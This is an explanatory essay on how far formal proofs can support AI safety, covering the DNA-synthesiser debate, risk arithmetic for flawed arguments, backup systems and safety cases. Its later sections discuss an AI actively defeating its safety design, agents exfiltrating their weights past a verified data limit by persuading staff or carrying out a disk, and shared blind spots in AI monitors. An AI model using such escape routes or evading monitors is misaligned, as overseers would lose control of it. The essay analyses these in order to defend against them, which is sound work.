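Proving the theorem about a list requires no biology. Its world model describes the machine's software and hardware, and what an attacker could do to them. The specification compares each order with the list. Proving this for the software should be no harder than some of the software proofs of 2026. The hardware is harder, and so is the chemistry, because synthesis sometimes gets a letter wrong. Unless the model includes such errors, the theorem covers only the commands the machine sends, not the molecules it produces.

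This theorem relies on a list of known pathogens, which leaves out those that nobody has described yet. A machine that rejects only exact matches would accept a slightly altered version of a listed pathogen, so the specification has to define how similar is too similar. A customer could also order permitted pieces and join them elsewhere, and no theorem about a single machine rules that out.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of approved sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. The machine would refuse everything else, including pathogens that nobody has thought of. This is much safer, but it is awkward for researchers, who often order DNA because it is new. There are 4^100 (about 10^60) possible sequences of just 100 letters, so the board can't approve them all in advance and would have to consider new orders as they arrive.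 The theorem would guarantee that the machine obeys the board, but we would still have to assume that the board is right when it judges a sequence harmless.

Omohundro says he was never proposing an automatic test of which sequences are safe for people. Dickson had some reason to think he was, because the 2023 paper calls for AI that makes biochemical designs only if they are provably safe for humans. The 2024 plan also includes a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. But the same plan also mentions synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is the theorem about a list.

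To prove that a machine never makes anything harmful, someone would need a model of what DNA does in living things. Dickson assumes this means simulating a body. Ammann suggests a test for viruses that would require much less computation. The verifier would check each protein encoded by the virus's genes against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling a patch of the cell's surface about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells.

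Ammann's test is a good example of a model that gains accuracy by predicting less, and it counters Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would be enough. Ammann admits that the test is too hard for today's methods. It would also prove less than "never harmful", because a sequence could carry a toxin gene, or belong to a virus that kills crops or livestock, without letting anything into a human cell. The 2024 plan's specification covers toxic chemicals as well as pathogens.

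Another difficulty, which better biology wouldn't solve, is that the same DNA sequence can help one laboratory develop a vaccine and another make a weapon. The risk then depends on the buyer as well as the DNA, so the world model would have to include the buyer's intentions. Barwise expected this problem to be much harder than modelling a computer.

Dickson is right that the theorem most people would want for the synthesiser is out of reach, but the advocates are right that a useful one is achievable. A list that a machine can't be made to ignore would be a large improvement because, as Omohundro points out, today's machines let anybody synthesise anything.

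### Where guarantees are feasible and where people need them

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 plan, but turned down an offer to be a co-author. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model, and that reality is complicated and partly unknown. He also argues that AI that serves only as a tool will lose out to AI that acts by itself, which is easy to build from the tool.

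Ammann and Omohundro largely accept the point about weights, but reply that they don't plan to prove anything about the large model, because the verifier checks only its output. Omohundro answers the second point by saying that engineers have always dealt with a complicated world by designing things simple enough to understand. Chip designers, for example, follow layout rules that make the finished chip behave as intended.

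This works best when the designer wants the product to be safe. Another of Omohundro's critics argued that a malicious engineer could follow every rule for building bridges and still design one that collapses, because the rules assume the engineer is trying to build a good bridge. An AI searching for designs that satisfy the rules might find such a bridge even without malice. The rules for its designs would have to be much more complete than the ones people now give each other.

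Omohundro argues that people don't need AI with goals of its own. He thinks an AI that receives a formal problem and returns a solution with a proof could solve any problem just as well. That is doubtful for work nobody knows how to state formally, such as comforting a patient or running a company. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the method would cover, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

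Hatfield-Dodds's most telling complaint is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of very powerful AI when discussing why guarantees matter. He calls the plan "vaporware" and wants to see a working demonstration. Others thought this unfair to a plan less than a year old, especially since funders were already paying for projects that would test it.

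Ammann's best answer is that narrow guarantees can reduce broad dangers. If power stations, water supplies and communications ran on verified software, a hostile AI or a person using one would have fewer ways to do damage. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but doesn't consider it an AI safety programme. What such a programme would leave out matters more than what it is called. A verified power station is as safe from a misaligned AI as from any other attacker, but verifying it doesn't prevent the AI from persuading people to do harm.

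He is less convincing about runtime monitors, which he thinks would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. The guarantee depends on a world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still fits, so a monitor is useful even when the proof is correct.

### What has changed since 2024

Dickson's remaining objection was that AI would not help soon enough. He accepted that it would get better at proving theorems, but thought the hard work was writing models and specifications. He expected major help with those to come only from superintelligent AI, if at all, and by then it would be too late. Ammann replied that ordinary AI assistants could draft models and look for surprising consequences, while human experts checked the results.

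The optimists have turned out to be right about proof, and sooner than most people expected. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that guaranteeing even fairly simple properties of software required a great deal of expert labour. Ammann reported that the best score on miniF2F, a test of formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Tegmark and others in 2025, asks language models to write a program and prove that it meets a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A year later AI systems were writing proofs millions of lines long about software that people use every day. AI can now verify code fully automatically, a capability that Tegmark and Omohundro said it still lacked in 2023.

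Those successes also weaken Dickson's claim that serious help would have to wait for superintelligence. The no-crash proofs of 2026 exposed hundreds of bugs, including some of a kind that attackers exploit. Specula's perfect score on recordings of real systems suggests that AI has become better at modelling existing software.

Dickson's distinction between proving and modelling has held up better. The AI models in the 2025 benchmark were given specifications to start from. The software proofs of 2026 contain models of processors, operating systems and network attackers, but none of a human body, an economy or a crowd. Engineers designed the processors and operating systems and can look up how they are supposed to work, but no such documentation exists for bodies, economies or crowds.

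Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks with verified code has also made much less progress than automatic proof. They hoped AI would use interpretability to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as verifiable code. So far, researchers have produced compact proofs about whole networks only for toy examples, and companies still run their most capable systems as neural networks.

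The largest government-backed public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 plan, started it, and Ammann now directs it. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that in early 2024 the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in fields where mistakes are dangerous. The programme also pays researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty.

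According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since moved away from the original plan for its second technical area and expanded its work on the mathematical tools. It still aims to build a toolkit for giving mathematical assurance about AI, but with more emphasis on applying it, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA now accepts proposals at any time, reviews them quarterly and expects to fund a small number.

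Cybersecurity and microelectronics are sensible places to start, because people design both the systems and much of their surroundings. Critics already thought proof could work in fields like these. Success there would produce safer chips and programs, and would help with a synthesiser that obeys a list. It would be only indirect evidence about guarantees for AI that deals with living things or persuades people, where the world model remains the weakest part.

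## How much confidence a proof adds

Suppose a team proves that, in its world model, an AI system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. The real chance could be much higher, because the model might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. They were writing about the safety of particle colliders, but the formula applies to any argument that a disaster is very unlikely:

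P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". The argument is sound if its reasoning is valid and its assumptions are true, and flawed otherwise. The team has proved a limit on P(harm | sound) and nothing about the other terms.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the assumptions is false, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. Then

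P(harm) ≈ 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in a thousand, a million times the proved figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second half of the formula.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists make such mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

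Safety arguments can also be flawed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the stars. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. Even in a universe where such disasters are common, anyone doing the calculation must live on a planet that has escaped so far, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion held, but the collider had relied for five years on an argument with a flaw that the experts had missed.

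### What lowers the risk

The example shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| The proved bound improves from one in a billion to one in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance of a false assumption falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The chance of disaster if an assumption is false falls from 10% to 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both chances fall | 1 in 100,000 |

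A tighter bound makes almost no difference. Testing the assumptions, or finding a proof that needs fewer of them, helps a lot. So does limiting the damage when an assumption fails. For example, CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor was wrong, but the assembler caught the resulting errors.

Engineers can lower the total risk by proving a weaker bound from assumptions that are more likely to be true. Suppose the team adopts a more cautious world model, which allows for more of what people and machines might do. The proved bound rises to one in 100,000, but the chance of a false assumption falls to 0.1%. The total risk drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000.

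The proof is still valuable. Without it, the team might put the chance of disaster at 2% even if all the proof's assumptions held, because the design could contain undiscovered mistakes. The total risk would then be about 2.1%, so the proof cuts it by a factor of about twenty. Any reasonable bound would provide most of that benefit.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can accurately measure the 1% or the 10%, but argue that crude estimates are enough to change the conclusion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people have to work with rough expert estimates when they can't avoid a choice, as with the Challenger space shuttle, for which there were no large trials to draw on. A company that released an AI system based on the proved bound alone would also be guessing, by treating the second half of the formula as zero.

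Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. It also quotes another physicist, Lisa Randall, who calls a prediction of low risk meaningless if the assumptions behind it are much more uncertain than that.

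### Long proofs and long lists of assumptions

Researchers who wanted proofs about AI have also warned against expecting certainty from them. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI, where researchers studied the Löbian obstacle, when he wrote *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). "Friendly" was MIRI's word for what most people now call aligned. Muehlhauser argued that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the specification covers everything people care about, or that a complex proof contains no mistake. He expected the specification to be much harder to get right than an ordinary security requirement, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at.

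Muehlhauser's summary was that an AI with a proof "might work" and one without a proof "definitely won't work". The first half agrees with the formula, but he gives no argument for the second half in the essay. Other evidence could in principle make the risk from an unproved system low, though that evidence would have to be very strong if the system rewrites itself, as the ones he had in mind do. He didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that a proof might cover only the top layer that controls the rest.

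Proof checkers have largely dealt with the worry about mistakes in the proof. If each step of a handwritten argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, an argument with 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing an error. But Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a 2005 message that if the axioms are consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. The user has to trust the axioms and the checker once, however long the proof is.

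Assumptions about the world don't have this advantage, because each can fail separately. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in components that involve judgements about the future, and the whole argument was much longer.

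### A tested system with a simple backup

A second line of defence lowers the risk because harm then requires both to fail. But engineers can't calculate the chance of both failing by multiplying the two failure rates unless the failures are independent. Suppose two programs can each shut down a reactor, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on one demand in a million. But some demands are hard for any program. If 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others, each still fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on the hard demands are unrelated, both fail together on one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

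Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that multiplying is justified if the second system is simple enough that it might be perfect. A system is perfect in their sense if it would never fail in the way that matters, however long people used it. Let a be the probability that the first system fails on a random demand, and b the probability that the second is not perfect. Then

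P(both fail) ≤ a × b

The proof has three steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. The second system can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance that both fail is therefore at most the chance that the first fails and the second is imperfect.
3. Whether the second system is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so if a and b are known, it gives no information about whether the first will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

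The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup was a much simpler hard-wired system without software. If a is one in 1,000 and b is one in 100, both systems fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. Testing a single system can support claims of failure rates only down to about one in 10,000.

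For the multiplication to work, either system must be able to bring about a safe state, such as a shut-down reactor, without the other. The tests behind a must also resemble real use, and nothing may make both systems fail at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding about what they are for. Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared causes by adding a probability C:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × a × b

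Guidance for British nuclear power stations recommends a limit of one in 100,000 for claims about C. With that value, the total in the example is about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both systems until a × b was one in 100 million, the total would still be about one in 100,000, because C would account for almost all of it.

A formal proof is strong evidence that the backup is perfect, but the specification could still be wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor checked for faults in the wiring that carries flight data. It treated any reported roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a fault. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working exactly as its designers specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument screens while they were trying to recover.

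An AI system could use the same arrangement, with a capable model that people can only test and a small verified module that blocks its actions or shuts it down. Carey's shutdown module would be one example. A second AI model is less suitable as the backup. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots and fall for the same tricks. The researchers expect hardware limits, human review or formal verification to be more independent. Two models are still better than one. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a telecommunications engineer recommends having separate AI systems write the code and its safeguards, much as companies avoid having programmers test their own work.

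### Attackers and systems that search

The value of a describes a random demand, so it means little against an attacker who has found an input on which the first system fails. For that attacker, a is 1, and the bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100. An attacker also changes the numbers in Ord and colleagues' formula. The 10% chance of disaster after a false assumption was reasonable if harm also required bad luck, but it is far too low if somebody is looking for a false assumption to exploit. If that chance is 100%, the total risk is one in 100. An attacker may also be able to make an assumption false, for instance by bribing the person responsible for keeping a machine disconnected from the internet.

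Cryptographers have long experience of attacks that use something a typical security proof leaves out. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his system without the key was as hard as factoring a large number, which people believe to be infeasible. Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI recounts that Ron Rivest soon noticed that the system would be much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choice. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a version of RSA, another encryption system, by studying the error messages it returned. Other attackers have recovered secrets by measuring how much power a computer uses.

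Attackers can also combine steps that are harmless on their own. The discussion of Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, describes an attack on the MySQL database that consisted only of normal-looking interactions. To prove that software is not a threat to anything else, someone would first have to write down all the ways such sequences can do damage.

An AI agent can find false assumptions the same way it finds gaps in a specification, without intending any harm. Suppose a world model wrongly shows one plan in a million as safe. A system that picks a plan at random will hardly ever pick one of these, but a system that compares ten million plans will come across about ten. It may well choose one, because the same mistake that makes a plan look safe can also make it look unusually good. For example, a model of a power grid that leaves out how hot the cables get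 will make overloading them look cheap.

Past failures mostly happened by accident, so they are a poor basis for estimating the risk from an AI that is actively trying to defeat its safety design. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that designs must be safe against such an AI. An estimate for one should therefore put P(harm | flawed), the probability of harm given a flaw, close to 1 unless there is a specific reason to think the AI could not find or use the flaw.

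### What a proof takes away from an attacker

The same reasoning is also a strong argument for proofs. If a proof shows that no input can break a program, and the models are right, searching harder doesn't help an attacker. Gekker and colleagues make this point, writing that verification eliminates "entire classes of vulnerabilities", while ordinary repairs remove individual flaws one at a time.

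One of their proposals is a verified network that limits how much data an AI agent can send out. If the limit is one gigabyte a day and the agent's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, sending out a copy would take almost three years. The agent could not speed this up with a clever sequence of messages, because the theorem covers every sequence. To go faster, it would have to tamper with the hardware or persuade somebody to carry a disk out.

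Closing off some escape routes helps less when the remaining ones are easy to use. If any employee can walk out with a disk, the agent loses little by having to use that route. But the company can search bags and lock the server room, and it knows it has to, because one of the proof's assumptions is that there are no other ways out.

### Recording a proof in a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present such reasoning to regulators as a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which reviews 112 studies, describes the usual structure. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this system is safe for these users and this task", and divides it into smaller claims. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an argument that the evidence supports it. Reviewers of a formal proof should compare the verified model with the real system and check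 that the proof is sound, that the tools are fit for the purpose and that every assumption can be traced.

A safety case for the limit on outgoing data might contain these entries:

| Claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem follows from its assumptions | Several independent checkers accept the proof | The checkers might share a bug |
| The network hardware matches the model | Tests, inspections and the manufacturer's documents | Somebody might have added a wireless device |
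| No data leaves by other routes | Searches and background checks on staff | The AI might persuade an employee |
| One gigabyte a day is a safe limit | A review of what would fit within it | A password takes up only a few bytes |
| All this is still true | A new proof and inspection after each change | Somebody might skip the procedure |

If reviewers are 99% confident in each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, they should be about 95% confident in the whole. Becoming almost certain of the first claim would raise that to only 96%. The other four claims need other kinds of evidence, most of it weaker than a proof.

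Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company search for them, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They found it very hard to produce credible numbers for an AI safety case, but thought that trying to do so improved the case. They also noted that confidence might increase if several different arguments supported the same claim, as with Sizewell's two protection systems.

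*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues that the steps in a safety case should be deductive, so that the top claim must be true if all the claims at the bottom are. Such a safety case resembles a proof, but people still have to judge the bottom claims from evidence. Making the steps deductive also exposes missing claims. For example, "The network enforces the limit, so the weights are safe" is not a valid deduction without the claim that the weights have no other way out.

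Existing safety cases handle the last row of the table worst. At most a tenth of the studies in the review linked their claims to monitoring after release. Aircraft software stays fixed once regulators approve it, but a company may retrain its AI model every few months, or its supplier may change the model without notice. The safety case therefore has to state which changes invalidate which evidence, and who must stop using the system until someone replaces that evidence.
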